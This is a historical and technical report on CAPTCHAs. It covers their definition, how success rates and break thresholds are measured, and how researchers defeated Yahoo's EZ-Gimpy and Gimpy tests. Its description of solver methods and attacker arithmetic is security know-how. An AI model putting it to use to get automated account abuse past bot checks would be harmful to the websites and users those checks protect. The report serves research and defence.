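# How Long CAPTCHAs Lasted and What Counts as Breaking One

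## What a CAPTCHA is and when its life begins and ends

A CAPTCHA is an automated test that a website uses to tell people from programs. The visitor reads distorted letters, picks out photographs or types the digits heard in a noisy recording, and a computer marks the answer. Manuel Blum, Luis von Ahn and John Langford coined the name at Carnegie Mellon University in 2000 as an acronym for "Completely Automated Public Turing Test to Tell Computers and Humans Apart". It refers to Alan Turing's 1950 test, in which a human judge, rather than a computer, questioned a person and a machine and tried to say which was which.

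### The abuse behind the first tests

Websites use CAPTCHAs mostly to guard free services that are harmless when used in small amounts. In *Protecting Websites with Reading-Based CAPTCHAs*, Baird and Luk describe actions that a site can tolerate when individuals perform them occasionally, but which become abusive when a program repeats them many times. One of their examples is an eBay seller who uses a program to rate himself favourably thousands of times.

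The search engine AltaVista let anyone submit a web address for indexing, which widened its coverage, but in 1997 some users were automating their submissions to skew its rankings. Andrei Broder and his colleagues built a filter to stop them. *Human Interactive Proofs and Document Image Analysis* (Baird and Popat, 2002) says the program chose letters at random, gave each a random typeface, then rotated and scaled them, sometimes adding background clutter. People could read the resulting image, but optical character recognition (OCR) software, which turns pictures of text into characters, could not. Broder told Baird and Popat that the filter had cut spam submissions by "over 95%". That figure comes from the operator and measures the fall in abuse, not how often a program could read the image.

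*Up to the Challenge* (Robinson, 2002) reports that Yahoo's chief scientist, Udi Manber, described the company's problem with bots to Blum's group at Carnegie Mellon in a September 2000 conference call. These programs were entering chat rooms to advertise products and gather personal information. Spam companies wrote others that signed up for hundreds of free email accounts and sent bulk mail from them. In response, Blum's group designed a family of tests, and Yahoo added one of them, a single distorted English word, to its registration process.

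Simpler defences had already failed elsewhere. In November 1999 the website Slashdot ran a poll on the best graduate school in computer science and recorded voters' network addresses to stop repeat voting. Students at Carnegie Mellon and then at MIT wrote voting programs anyway. *Telling Humans and Computers Apart Automatically* (von Ahn, Blum and Langford, 2004) reports that MIT received 21,156 votes, Carnegie Mellon 21,032 and every other school fewer than 1,000.

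### The definition of 2003

*CAPTCHA* (von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, 2003) defines a CAPTCHA as a program that can generate and grade tests that most people can pass but current computer programs cannot.

The program must generate an unlimited supply of tests, with answers, by itself. A puzzle that asks the visitor to click on the climber's glasses in a photograph fails this requirement because somebody has to prepare each picture and instruction by hand. The program must also be public, meaning that its code and data are open and only the random numbers behind each test stay hidden. Von Ahn and his co-authors imagined a test that draws paragraphs from a large secret book, mixes them with machine-made ones and asks whether a given paragraph makes sense. Such a test might well separate people from programs, but they refused to call it a CAPTCHA because anyone who obtained the book could pass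 without any advance in software.

In the paper's formal definition, a test is an (α, β, η)-CAPTCHA if at least a fraction α of people pass it with probability greater than β, and if any program that passes with probability greater than η could serve as the main component of a solution to a hard problem in artificial intelligence. A problem is hard if no current program solves it and researchers in the field agree that a solution would be difficult to find. Von Ahn and colleagues saw no way to prove that no program can pass a test that people can pass, because if the brain is a kind of program, at least one program already does.

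Because the definition refers to current programs, a test can stop being a CAPTCHA as programs improve, even if nobody changes the test. The definition also leaves η open, and how low a program's success must stay became a separate dispute. Common usage has meanwhile grown looser. For example, *Gotta CAPTCHA ’Em All* (Guerar, Verderame and colleagues, 2021) includes schemes that judge a visitor by behaviour or phone sensor readings.

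### Why a break might be welcome

The 2003 paper took its strategy from cryptography. Some ciphers depend on the difficulty of factoring a 1024-bit number, and attempts to break them have advanced the mathematics of factoring. A CAPTCHA similarly depends on an unsolved problem in AI. The authors called this a win-win situation because websites can tell people from programs until someone breaks the CAPTCHA, and whoever breaks it has solved a problem the field considered hard. That solution is useful as long as the designers chose a useful problem.

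They expected CAPTCHAs to be broken. Most AI problems that researchers had stated precisely and publicised had eventually been solved, they wrote, citing chess, and many people in the field believed that all the hard ones would be. This mattered less to them than it would to a cipher designer, because a CAPTCHA has to hold only for the short time a visitor takes to answer, while an encrypted letter may have to stay secret for years and so withstand programs that nobody has written yet. A solver invented next year cannot be used to open accounts this year, and the operator can switch to a different problem.

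The early designers hoped CAPTCHAs would last a long time. According to Baird and Popat, Blum, von Ahn and Langford wanted a test to resist automatic attack "for many years", even after its algorithm was published. The 2002 *SIAM News* article *Can Hard AI Problems Foil Internet Interlopers?* called for a problem that researchers were confident would stay unsolved for a very long time.

A break also helps some people and hurts others. When two Berkeley researchers defeated Yahoo's word test in 2002, Blum told Robinson that he was grateful. As an academic, Manber thought the result was nice, but he added, "with my Yahoo hat on, there's more work to be done."

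A more serious difficulty is that the argument holds only if the attacker has to solve the hard problem, and many attackers avoid it. Guerar and colleagues describe a class of side-channel attacks, which exploit a flaw in one scheme's design without solving the underlying AI problem. For example, if every image contains the same number of characters, an attacker can estimate where to cut between them without finding the gaps. Under the formal definition, a test that a program can pass without solving the hard problem was never a CAPTCHA, but that does little to help a website that already uses such a test. In 2002 Blum still only hoped to prove theorems linking particular tests to hard AI problems, so judging whether a given break advanced AI requires looking at how the solver worked.

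### What a success rate counts

Published figures that look alike may measure different things, so this report defines four terms. A challenge is one complete puzzle, which the solver passes or fails as a whole. An item is one part of a challenge, such as a letter, a photograph or a grid tile. A session is one visit, in which the solver may face several challenges before passing or giving up. Unless otherwise stated, the success rate is the share of challenges that a solver passes.

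Bursztein, Martin and Mitchell (2011), in *Text-based CAPTCHA Strengths and Weaknesses*, note that web services usually limit the number of attempts from one network address, which gives an attacker reason to skip challenges where the program's guess is doubtful. They therefore report two further measures. Coverage is the share of challenges the solver chooses to answer, and precision is the share of those answers that are correct. If a program sees 1,000 challenges, answers 200 and gets 150 right, its coverage is 20%, its precision is 75%, and its success rate over all 1,000 is the product of the two, 15%. A report could fairly give either 75% or 15%, so the reader needs to know which measure it uses.

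A program's chance of passing also depends on how many tries a site allows and how many passes it requires. With a success rate of 15% and five independent tries, the program has a 56% chance of passing at least once. If the site demands two passes in a row, the chance on a single pair of challenges drops to about 2%. Von Ahn and colleagues relied on this kind of repetition to strengthen a weakening test, since a program that passes one time in ten passes twice in a row only one time in a hundred. They showed that if people succeed more often than programs, by however small a gap, a site can tell them apart as reliably as the designer wants by setting enough challenges and requiring enough passes. In their general bound, the number of challenges rises with the inverse square of the gap, so halving the gap makes the session about four times as long. People will not put up with very long sessions,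 so a gap that suffices in theory may be useless on a registration page.

The same arithmetic applies within a single challenge. If a solver gets each item right with probability a, errors on different items are independent, and all k items must be right, the solver passes the challenge with probability a^k. A program that names 90% of letters correctly would then pass a six-letter challenge 0.9^6, or about 53%, of the time, so one person may report 90% and another 53% for the same program.

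To read distorted text, a solver has to find where each character begins and ends (segmentation) before it can name the character (recognition). In *Building Segmentation Based Human-Friendly Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)*, where "human interaction proof" is another name for a CAPTCHA, Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues (2005) calculated the success rate by multiplying the segmentation rate by the recognition rate once for each character. On the seven-character test of the email provider Mailblocks, their program segmented 88.8% of images correctly and then recognised 95.9% of characters, so its success rate was 0.888 × 0.959^7, or 66.2%. On the five-character test at Register.com, which sells web addresses, it segmented 95.4% of images correctly but recognised only 87.1% of characters, so its success rate was 47.8%. The lower recognition rate outweighed the advantages of easier segmentation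 and two fewer characters.

Designers can make a CAPTCHA harder for programs by adding items, since a solver must get every item right. A program that is 90% accurate per item passes 53% of six-item challenges but only 28% of twelve-item ones. A person who is 99% accurate per item drops only from 94% to 89%. Longer challenges help while people are clearly better than programs at single items, but they become less useful as that gap closes.

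The rule holds only if the items are independent and the solver must get all of them right. Letters in a dictionary word are not independent, since a solver that has read most of the word can often guess the rest. Some schemes also allow mistakes. If the six-item challenge allows one, the program with 90% accuracy per item passes 89% of the time instead of 53%.

### When the clock starts and stops

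A scheme's lifespan runs from its deployment to some stated end, and even the deployment date can be hard to establish. Baird and Popat date AltaVista's filter to 1997, but Broder told them in January 2002 that it had been running for "over a year", which alone would suggest 2000. The statements are compatible, but they leave the start date uncertain by about three years. Dates may also refer to different versions of a test. The survey by Guerar and colleagues lists Gmail's text test under 2006, although Chellapilla and Simard had already attacked challenges from Gmail's sign-up page in their 2004 paper *Using Machine Learning to Break Visual Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)*.

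At least four events might count as the end of a CAPTCHA scheme's life, and they can be years apart.

The first published break is the easiest to date, because a paper or a news report carries a date. Someone may have broken the CAPTCHA earlier without publishing, so this is only the latest date by which a break was possible. The date also depends on the success rate required. Before the Berkeley program passed more than 80% of Yahoo's challenges in September 2002, Henry Baird and Monica Chew had adapted an OCR program that passed about 20%, as Robinson reports. Counting 20% as a break therefore gives an earlier date.

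For the operator, the first break seen in real abuse matters more. *Designing Human Friendly Human Interaction Proofs (HIPS)*, another paper by the Microsoft group (Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues, 2005), describes these tests as challenges "too hard to be economically solved by computers". By that standard, a test still works if the laboratory program that solves it costs more to build and run than the accounts are worth. Breaks in real abuse are hard to confirm, because spammers do not publish their methods and a wave of fraudulent accounts may come from either a program or people paid to type the answers, which look much the same to the website.

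A generic break is the first success by a program that handles many schemes without a redesign for each. Early attacks were not generic. Chellapilla and Simard used the same neural network design to recognise characters in every scheme, but they had to write a separate segmentation routine for each one, and they expected that new fonts or a new style of clutter would require extensive work from an attacker. A generic solver removes most of that protection, along with the value of switching to a new design of the same type. Bursztein, Martin and Mitchell now warn on their 2011 paper's web page that its attack techniques and its advice to designers are obsolete because generalised techniques have since appeared.

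The last event on the list is withdrawal by the operator. This may come long after a break. Yahoo brought in a second-generation test in August 2004, almost two years after the Berkeley result. An operator may also withdraw an unbroken test because visitors dislike it or because it costs too much to run. It is not always clear what counts as withdrawal, because there is no obvious line between a new test and an adjustment. Chellapilla and colleagues observed that Yahoo's new version abandoned dictionary words and replaced its old background textures with intersecting lines and arcs, while Register.com only added digits to its letters. Most people would call Yahoo's version a new test and Register.com's an adjustment.

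That difficulty is greatest with a centrally run service, where one company supplies challenges to many websites from its own servers. The company can change the distortion, the pictures or the difficulty at any time, without any action by the sites. It can also respond to a particular attack. Baird and Chew's program always solved the same images, so an operator could have defeated it by leaving those images out. Researchers test a solver on challenges collected over a limited period, and the service may be showing something else by the time their paper appears. An attack can work, fail after a change and work again once its makers have adapted it, while the service keeps running.

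A CAPTCHA's name may also outlive its original puzzle. reCAPTCHA began with distorted words scanned from old books, and in 2014 its owner, Google, moved it towards judging visitors by their behaviour. A break of any version can be dated if the report specifies which version the solver faced and when. A single end date for reCAPTCHA would apply to only one of these versions.

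## Which success rate makes a CAPTCHA broken

Researchers have proposed success rates of 0.01%, 0.6%, 1%, 5% and more than 50% as the threshold for calling a CAPTCHA broken. A program that passes 3% of challenges meets three of these thresholds but not the other two. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about the attacker, especially how many attempts the attacker can make.

### Where the thresholds come from

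The strictest figure comes from a 2005 paper on segmentation by Chellapilla and colleagues at Microsoft, who wrote that people should pass close to 90% of the time and that "automatic scripts should not be more successful than 1 in 10,000". They chose 90% to spare people from retrying, and derived 0.01% from the cost of hiring people to solve the challenges. For example, if one automated attempt costs a ten-thousandth of what a worker charges for a pass, a program that passes once in 10,000 attempts costs the same as the worker, and one that passes more often is cheaper. The Microsoft group therefore thought that a challenge which people pass 90% of the time and programs 1% of the time might not keep programs out.

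They begin their sentence with the condition that the figure depends on the cost of the attack and the value of the service, but later authors tended to drop it. Bursztein and colleagues quote only the second half of the sentence and call it the design goal for CAPTCHAs. *A Low-Cost Attack against the hCaptcha System* (Hossen and Hei, 2021) counts a scheme as broken once a bot passes more than 0.01% of challenges, whatever the site protects.

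Random guessing is enough to break some schemes by this standard. Yahoo's first test used a dictionary of about 561 words, so a program that picked a word at random would pass 0.18% of the time, which Chellapilla and colleagues counted as more than enough for a break. Asirra, a later Microsoft scheme, asks people to find the cats among 12 photographs of cats and dogs. Guessing at random on each photograph gives the right answer once in 4,096 challenges, or 0.024% of the time. Hossen and Hei report that Asirra's designers, Elson, Douceur and colleagues, relaxed the tolerable rate to 0.6% in *Asirra* (2007).

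Bursztein and colleagues called a 0.01% threshold too ambitious because random guesses can succeed, and they counted a scheme as broken at a 1% success rate. Their objection is good when a CAPTCHA has few possible answers, as Asirra does. It is weaker for random text, since a blind guess at five letters and digits succeeds about once in 60 million attempts.

Their 1% threshold also applies to precision, so challenges that a program skips don't count. A program that answers one challenge in 100 and gets 1% of those right reaches the threshold, even though it solves only 0.01% of all challenges.

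In *CAPTCHAs*, a 2010 survey of tests then in use, many of them on German websites, Baecher, Fischlin and colleagues attribute the 5% rule of thumb to the developers of reCAPTCHA. Under this rule, a system should count as broken if computers can solve more than 5% of its puzzles, not counting attacks that use cheap human labour. Baecher and colleagues add that what counts as broken depends heavily on the application, because a program that posts advertisements on a blog may do less harm than one that tries to break into an email account.

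Hossen and Hei aimed for a success rate above 50%. They assumed an attacker with one computer, little memory and one network address, who could not risk failing often. They set this figure as a target for an attack and did not suggest that a scheme is safe if programs pass 40% of its challenges.

### What each rate gives an attacker

Suppose an attacker controls 10,000 network addresses, perhaps through infected home computers, and a website allows ten attempts a day from each, or 100,000 in total. The table below shows how many passes each success rate would produce for this attacker and for one with a single address.

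It also includes 20%, a rate that bots may have achieved in real abuse, though nobody proposed it as a threshold. Virus Bulletin's *Evading CAPTCHA* (2008) quotes researchers who believed that spammers' bots were opening Gmail accounts and solving about one challenge in five.

| Success rate | Source of the figure | Passes from 10,000 addresses | Passes from one address |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | Chellapilla and colleagues | 10 a day | 1 in 1,000 days |
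| 0.6% | Elson and colleagues, as reported by Hossen and Hei | 600 a day | 1 in 17 days |
| 1% | Bursztein and colleagues | 1,000 a day | 1 in 10 days |
| 5% | reCAPTCHA's developers, as reported by Baecher and colleagues | 5,000 a day | 1 in 2 days |
| 20% | Gmail bots, as reported by Virus Bulletin | 20,000 a day | 2 a day |
| 50% | Hossen and Hei | 50,000 a day | 5 a day |

The highest success rate a site can tolerate is the number of false passes it can handle in a day divided by the number of attempts the attacker can make in that time. Suppose an email provider can find and close 1,000 fraudulent accounts a day and faces the attacker with 10,000 addresses. If it allows 1,000 attempts a day from each address, it can tolerate a success rate of only 0.01%, the Microsoft group's figure. If it allows ten, it can tolerate 1%, and if it allows two, 5%. A CAPTCHA that is adequate on one site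 could therefore be useless on another.

In *Machine learning attacks against the Asirra CAPTCHA*, Golle (2008) described a program that passed 10.3% of Asirra's challenges, well above every threshold in the table except Hossen and Hei's. He called this a serious threat if a site did not limit how many challenges a program could request and attempt. He also tested a safeguard that Asirra's designers had proposed, the token bucket, which gives each visitor a limited number of tries. He concluded that with this limit, a site could still use Asirra and keep a good balance between security and convenience.

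Three of the designers, Douceur, Elson and Howell (2009), describe the mechanism in a patent application, *Counteracting Random Guess Attacks Against Human Interactive Proofs with Token Buckets*. The site attaches one allowance to the visitor's network address and another to the session. Once an allowance runs out, the site can treat even a correct answer as wrong. This lowers the success rate of a program that relies on many guesses, although the program is no worse at recognising the pictures.

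Limiting attempts also blocks some people. If people pass 90% of the time, a limit of one attempt turns away one visitor in ten, while a limit of two turns away one in a hundred. Baecher and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on network addresses to identify attackers, because everyone in a university or company may share one public address and a site may mistake them for a single attacker. An attacker can also acquire more addresses. Doubling the addresses doubles the number of attempts and halves the success rate that the site can tolerate. *Making Defeating CAPTCHAs Harder for Bots* (2017) recommends safeguards to reduce a bot's chances of getting through but warns that none is foolproof.

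An attacker may also be able to raise a low success rate. *All About Uncertainties and Traps* (Hernández-Castro, Li and R-Moreno, 2020) studied a scheme meant to stop attackers from learning from the site's decisions about which answers pass. It found by calculation and simulation that an attacker could still learn from those decisions and raise any reasonable initial success rate to as much as 100%. This is an argument for strict thresholds, at least for schemes with the same weakness, because a program that passes 1% of challenges today may soon pass many more.

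### How many challenges a test needs

A measured success rate can be a poor estimate near the low thresholds. Bursztein and colleagues asked for a test set of at least 1,000 challenges, none of them used to train the program. They considered it useful to run early experiments with cross-validation, which repeatedly divides one collection into training and test portions. But they did not think it was enough to declare a scheme insecure, because a real attacker faces challenges the program has never seen. A large test set also reduces the effect of luck. With 100 challenges, a program could reach the 1% threshold by solving a single easy one, but with 1,000 it has to solve ten.

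A program that passes 10 of 1,000 challenges has a measured success rate of 1%, but the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. If it passes 1 of 100, the measured rate is the same, but the interval runs from about 0.03% to 5.4%, which includes three of the proposed thresholds. A tester who wants good evidence that the true rate exceeds 1% should require at least 16 passes in 1,000, because a program whose true rate is exactly 1% would pass that many less than 5% of the time.

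Smaller tests are adequate when the success rate is far above the threshold. Baecher and colleagues used only 100 challenges from each of two German government sites, and their program passed 70% on one and 68% on the other. They acknowledged that the samples looked small, but a program with a true success rate of 5% could not plausibly reach 70% by luck. They also describe an attack on an early version of reCAPTCHA that is much harder to judge by their rule. The attack's author claimed a 5% success rate on 200 challenges, which means about ten passes. The interval runs from roughly 2.4% to 9%, so the true rate could be above or below 5%.

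Showing that a program falls below a threshold can take far more work. A program with a true success rate of 0.01% fails n challenges in a row with probability 0.9999^n, which falls to 5% at about n = 30,000. A tester therefore needs about that many consecutive failures to rule out a rate of 0.01% or more with 95% confidence. If the program passes once, the tester needs about 47,000 challenges in total. At the same confidence level, ruling out a rate of 1% or more takes 299 consecutive failures, and ruling out 5% or more takes 59.

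Few researchers have that many challenges with known answers. Bursztein and colleagues paid people to label 11,000 from each scheme, which would still have been too few to show that a program's success rate was below 0.01%. A thousand straight failures rule out only rates above about 0.3%. A study can therefore easily show that a CAPTCHA fails the Microsoft group's standard, but can rarely show that it meets it. Even 30,000 failures would be evidence only about the program tested and the version of the scheme it faced.

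### When programs match people

Another approach uses no fixed threshold and counts a CAPTCHA as broken only when a program does as well as people. The approach follows from an argument by von Ahn and colleagues that a site can widen any gap between the two by setting more challenges. Suppose people pass a challenge 95% of the time and a program passes 20% of the time. If the site requires three passes in a row, people get through 86% of the time and the program 0.8%. The program therefore weakens the CAPTCHA but does not break it. Once a program does as well as people, extra challenges keep out both equally.

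This standard usually gives a later date than a fixed threshold, and it may be of little use to a site that is already dealing with thousands of fake accounts. The Microsoft group's objection applies here too, since they doubted that even a gap between 90% and 1% would be enough. A site can still use the gap to tell whether there is anything left to strengthen with attempt limits and repeated challenges.

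Comparing programs with people also requires measuring how well people do, and their success rates vary greatly between CAPTCHAs. Elson and colleagues reported that people could solve Asirra 99.6% of the time in under 30 seconds. In earlier studies of audio CAPTCHAs, listeners scored only 31% to 43%. A program that passes 45% of challenges would therefore do at least as well as people on those audio tests but far worse than people on Asirra.

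The audio figures come from earlier work reviewed by Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023) in *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*. For their own study, they inspected 200 popular websites to see which CAPTCHAs were in use, then recruited 1,000 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks. Each participant solved ten challenges of different types. Half knew the study was about CAPTCHAs, while the others believed it was about creating accounts and met the challenges when they submitted registration forms. A follow-up study of people who gave up brought the totals to 1,400 participants and 14,000 challenges.

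Searles and colleagues compared the participants' results with the best published results for programs. The human times are averages, and the ranges cover different settings and versions of each test. hCaptcha asks visitors to select matching pictures, and Geetest asks them to slide a puzzle piece into place.

| Challenge | People, seconds | People, accuracy | Programs, seconds | Programs, accuracy |
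|---|---|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA checkbox | 3.1–4.9 | 71–85% | 1.4 | 100% |
| Distorted text | 9–15.3 | 50–84% | under 1 | 99.8% |
| reCAPTCHA images | 15–26 | 81% | 17.5 | 85% |
| hCaptcha | 18–32 | 71–81% | 14.9 | 98% |
| Geetest slider | 28–30 | not available | 5.3 | 96% |

*Observing CAPTCHAS “in the Wild”* (Searles and Tsudik, 2023), a summary of the work, concludes that image, text, game, slider and behavioural CAPTCHAs "can no longer distinguish between live humans and bots". The table supports this better for some types than for others.

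The program's advantage over people is clearest on hCaptcha. People passed 81.4% of challenges on the easy setting and 70.6% on the difficult one. The program's figures of 98% and 14.9 seconds are attributed to the paper by Hossen and Hei, although a version of that paper gives 95.93% and 18.76 seconds. Both accuracy figures are well above the human rates. The difference is much smaller on reCAPTCHA's images. Google showed pictures to only about 130 participants on the easy setting and 280 on the hard one, so the human figure of 81% is uncertain by several percentage points. The program's 85% suggests that it matched people, but not that it outperformed them.

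The text result is harder to interpret because Searles and colleagues had no answer key. They showed each image to three people and used agreement between at least two of them as a substitute for accuracy. Agreement ranged from 50% on the hardest type to 84% on the easiest, or from 73% to 93% when they ignored capitalization. The participants read text from three particular websites, while the program's 99.8% came from earlier work by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues on other material, so the figures do not compare people and programs on the same test.

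The table's human accuracy figures for the checkbox, 85% on the easy setting and 71% on the hard one, are a poor measure of accuracy. Google decides whether a click is enough or whether the visitor must also solve a picture challenge, and these are the percentages of participants who saw only the checkbox. They seem to record how often Google required only a click, rather than how often people made a mistake. For games, Searles and colleagues measured how long people took on two Arkose Labs puzzles but had no accuracy figures for people or programs, so this comparison doesn't support their conclusion about that type.

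Solving times also depend on the setting. People who thought they were creating accounts took 26.7% longer on average than those who knew the study was about CAPTCHAs, which suggests that ordinary visitors are slower than many laboratory studies imply. The results cover only people who were willing to finish. In the follow-up study, 174 of the 574 people who started gave up before the end, and accuracy figures do not include the customers a site loses this way.

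*User Perception of CAPTCHAs* (Reddy and Cheng, 2024) reports a newer survey, which asked computer science students and Mechanical Turk workers whether they could generally solve a CAPTCHA on the first attempt. Of the 253 who answered, 28% said always, 69% said frequently and 3% said rarely. "Frequently" could mean 60% of the time or 95%, so these answers cannot show whether people still meet the Microsoft group's 90% target. In the 2023 measurements, people fell short of that target on both reCAPTCHA's images and hCaptcha.

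## Gimpy and EZ-Gimpy at Yahoo

Yahoo's registration pages used EZ-Gimpy, the simpler of two related tests by Blum's group at Carnegie Mellon. An EZ-Gimpy image shows one bent and stretched English word against grid lines, swirls or random noise, and the visitor types the word. The harder test, Gimpy, shows ten words that overlap in pairs, and the visitor has to type any three. Von Ahn and colleagues describe Gimpy as showing seven words, probably because some of the ten are repeats.

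Yahoo chose the easier test for its visitors' sake. According to *Can Hard AI Problems Foil Internet Interlopers?*, Manber was reluctant to use full Gimpy without more user testing because the harder test might put off many people trying to register.

The group began its work after Manber's call in September 2000. An Associated Press report (Crissey 2002) and a Berkeley press release both say that Yahoo started using the test in 2001, but neither gives a month. Baird and Popat list Yahoo among the companies using "similar methods" by the summer of 2000, but that was before Manber's call, so they must mean something other than EZ-Gimpy.

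Blum's group invited several AI researchers to examine its tests, including Jitendra Malik, a computer vision specialist at Berkeley. Malik predicted in the April 2002 *SIAM News* article that he could defeat EZ-Gimpy fairly easily. He said of full Gimpy, "I don't know how to solve it, yet." He also thought that writing a program for a single puzzle would waste a researcher's time, because a simple change to the puzzle would defeat the program. By September he and his doctoral student Greg Mori had attacked both tests with a technique they had not designed for CAPTCHAs.

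### From edges to letters to words

The technique uses shape contexts, which are rough descriptions of a shape from one point on its edge. The program samples points along the edges in an image, centres a grid of rings and sectors on one of them, and counts how many of the other points fall in each cell. The cells are smaller near the centre, so nearby parts of the shape count for more than distant ones. If a letter bends slightly, most of its points stay in the same cells, so the description changes little. For the Gimpy tests, Mori and Malik also recorded the direction of the edges in each cell.

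Mori and Malik's *Recognizing Objects in Adversarial Clutter* presents two programs based on these descriptions. The first looks for letters and then assembles them into words.

The program starts with one clean picture of each letter of the alphabet, which yields about 2,600 shape contexts. It then computes a few dozen more at points in the challenge image. Background texture produces edges almost everywhere, so the program favours points where the texture changes, which are more likely to lie on a letter. Each point counts as a vote for the letters it resembles and for where they would have to be. This usually leaves between 5 and 30 candidate letters, many of them false.

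Next, the program links two candidates if the second could follow the first in a word, lying to its right without too much overlap or too wide a gap. Most of the resulting strings are nonsense, and the program discards them using EZ-Gimpy's dictionary of 561 words, which Carnegie Mellon had published with the code. It keeps the word "profit", for example, only if it has found candidates for "pro", "rof", "ofi" and "fit". This check leaves between one and ten words.

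The program then makes a slow, careful comparison of only the remaining words. It bends each word's clean letters to fit the image, scores how well they match, and answers with the word that has the best average score.

This program identified the word in 158 of 191 EZ-Gimpy images, or 83%. Mori and Malik generated 200 images with Carnegie Mellon's public code and used the other nine to adjust the program's settings. They did not collect images from Yahoo's site, so the figure applies to Yahoo only if Yahoo's version matched the public one.

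The letter-based approach fails on full Gimpy, where another word covers most of the letters. Even a person can rarely identify a letter-sized piece of a Gimpy image. The second program therefore looks for whole words, starting with their first two and last two letters, which are often the clearest parts. Gimpy's dictionary had 411 words with 128 different opening pairs, so a correct opening pair leaves about three words on average. The program shortlists about 20 words, then cuts the list to about four by comparing shape contexts wide enough to span several letters. For each of the four, it erases the edges that would belong to that word and searches the rest for the word underneath. It then scores the possible word pairs and submits the three best words from the whole image.

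Mori and Malik's program passed 8 of the 24 Gimpy challenges they tested, or 33%. The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 16% to 55%, but even 16% is well above most of the proposed thresholds for a broken scheme.

They noted that a program that identifies single words correctly 70% of the time, with independent errors, would get three right only about 34% of the time (0.7^3). Their results fit this calculation. The program found at least one correct word in 92% of the images, at least two in 75% and all three in 33%, so 67% of the words it submitted were correct.

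Mori and Malik ran the whole-word program on the same 191 EZ-Gimpy images, without the step that separates overlapping words. It identified the word correctly in 176 of them, or 92%, which is the figure later papers usually quote.

### The figures of 2002

The first news reports gave lower success rates. In November 2002 Robinson reported more than 80% on EZ-Gimpy and about 20% on Gimpy. ScienceBlog's *Researchers Crack Web Bot Security System*, which reproduces the Berkeley press release, gives 83% and 30%.

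The press release describes the letter-based program, and the 83% it reports matches that program's result on the 191 images. The later 92% therefore came from a different method on the same images. Mori called the 30% result on full Gimpy part of "a work in progress". In a sample of 24, solving one more CAPTCHA raises the success rate by about four percentage points, so the difference between 30% and 33% means little.

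Unlike Baird and Chew's earlier program, Mori and Malik's program samples its points at random, so it can fail on an image in one run and solve it in another. Yahoo therefore could not protect its test by leaving out certain images. In 2002 the program took about a minute per image. Mori and Malik's project page, *Breaking a Visual CAPTCHA*, later gave the time as a few seconds.

### Matching every word in the dictionary

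In 2004 Moy, Jones and colleagues at the Californian company Areté Associates reached a 99% success rate on EZ-Gimpy. Their method, described in *Distortion Estimation Techniques in Solving Visual CAPTCHAs*, compared each challenge with a clean picture of every word in the dictionary instead of looking for letters.

Their program first removes the background, using what the team knew about the kinds of clutter in EZ-Gimpy. For instance, it finds a grid by looking for regularly spaced lines. It then picks the three small discs in each clean picture that look least like the rest of the word, and finds where they fit best in the challenge. It works outwards from there, laying down 24 overlapping patches of the clean picture and turning, stretching or shrinking each to fit. The answer is the word whose patches match best overall.

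The team developed the program on 1,000 images and tested it on another 1,000. It got 10 of the test images wrong and took about 18 seconds per image. Whereas Mori and Malik used the dictionary to narrow down what they had found in the image, Moy and colleagues started with the dictionary and worked out how each word would have to be distorted to produce the image, which is practical with a dictionary of 561 words.

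They also attacked Gimpy-r, a related test that shows four random letters instead of overlapping words. The letters come from a set of 19, so there are 130,321 possible answers, too many to compare one by one. The program therefore separates the four letters, straightens each one and measures how far its outline would have to move to match each clean letter. It compares letters that contain a loop, such as "b" and "o", only with one another.

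By itself, this comparison got all four letters right in 52% of the team's own 564 images. Moy and colleagues then studied which letters the program confused and added rules for particular pairs, such as checking the height of the arch to tell "h" from "n", which raised the success rate to 85%. On 736 new images that von Ahn supplied for a blind test, the program passed 576, or 78%. The team blamed the drop on tuning the program too closely to their own images.

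### Object recognition or a short word list

These results help show whether EZ-Gimpy was broken because programs had become good at recognising shapes in clutter or because it had only 561 possible answers. Chellapilla and Simard's program is a useful comparison because it attacked EZ-Gimpy without using the dictionary.

| Program | Test | Use of a dictionary | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chellapilla and Simard | EZ-Gimpy | None | 34.4% |
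| Mori and Malik, letters first | EZ-Gimpy | Rejects strings that are not words | 83% |
| Mori and Malik, whole words | EZ-Gimpy | Supplies the shapes to look for | 92% |
| Moy and colleagues | EZ-Gimpy | Supplies a picture of every answer | 99% |
| Moy and colleagues | Gimpy-r | None, as the letters are random | 78% |

On EZ-Gimpy, the programs that relied more on the dictionary did better, but the dictionary can't account for the whole difference because the programs also found and compared shapes differently. Chellapilla and Simard's program separated the letters correctly in 56.2% of images and read all of them correctly in about 61% of those. Correcting every misread letter with a dictionary would have raised its success rate only to 56.2%. To reach 83%, a program also had to find letters in the clutter better. The dictionary helped Mori and Malik do that too, since it let them tolerate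 many false letters and discard them later.

A short word list helped mainly because it let a program turn a partial reading into a complete answer. A program that can read only the two ends of a word may have just one or two candidates left, whereas with random letters it would have to read every character. Random guessing helps very little. It rarely passes EZ-Gimpy, and if a full Gimpy image contains seven different words out of 411, three random guesses are all correct only about once in 328,000 attempts.

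There is good evidence that the shape-matching part was general. Malik and his former student Serge Belongie had already used shape contexts on handwritten digits and three-dimensional objects, and according to the press release, Malik and Mori wrote the program for EZ-Gimpy in only five days. The program learned its letters from 26 clean pictures rather than hundreds of labelled challenges. Blum told Robinson he was particularly pleased that Malik and Mori had used such a general technique. Mori and Malik acknowledged that flat words are a limited test of object recognition because the viewpoint and lighting don't change.

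The techniques were general, but the dictionary contributed a good deal to success rates above 80% on EZ-Gimpy. A program also reached 78% on the distorted letters of Gimpy-r without a dictionary, though it needed rules written for that particular set of letters. Von Ahn and colleagues, who held that breaking a CAPTCHA should advance AI, considered Mori and Malik's work significant progress in text recognition, but its central technique was older than the attack.

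### Why Yahoo replaced the test

Peck still gives EZ-Gimpy as the test for new Yahoo Mail accounts in a set of slides dated 27 January 2004, *CAPTCHAs (also known as Reverse Turing Tests) and Password Security*. Chellapilla and Simard date its replacement, a test of random letters and digits, to August 2004, although elsewhere in the same paper they label the new test "after Sept'04".

EZ-Gimpy lasted between 9 and 21 months if the Berkeley result of September 2002 counts as its end, depending on when in 2001 Yahoo adopted it. If its withdrawal counts as the end, it lasted about three years.

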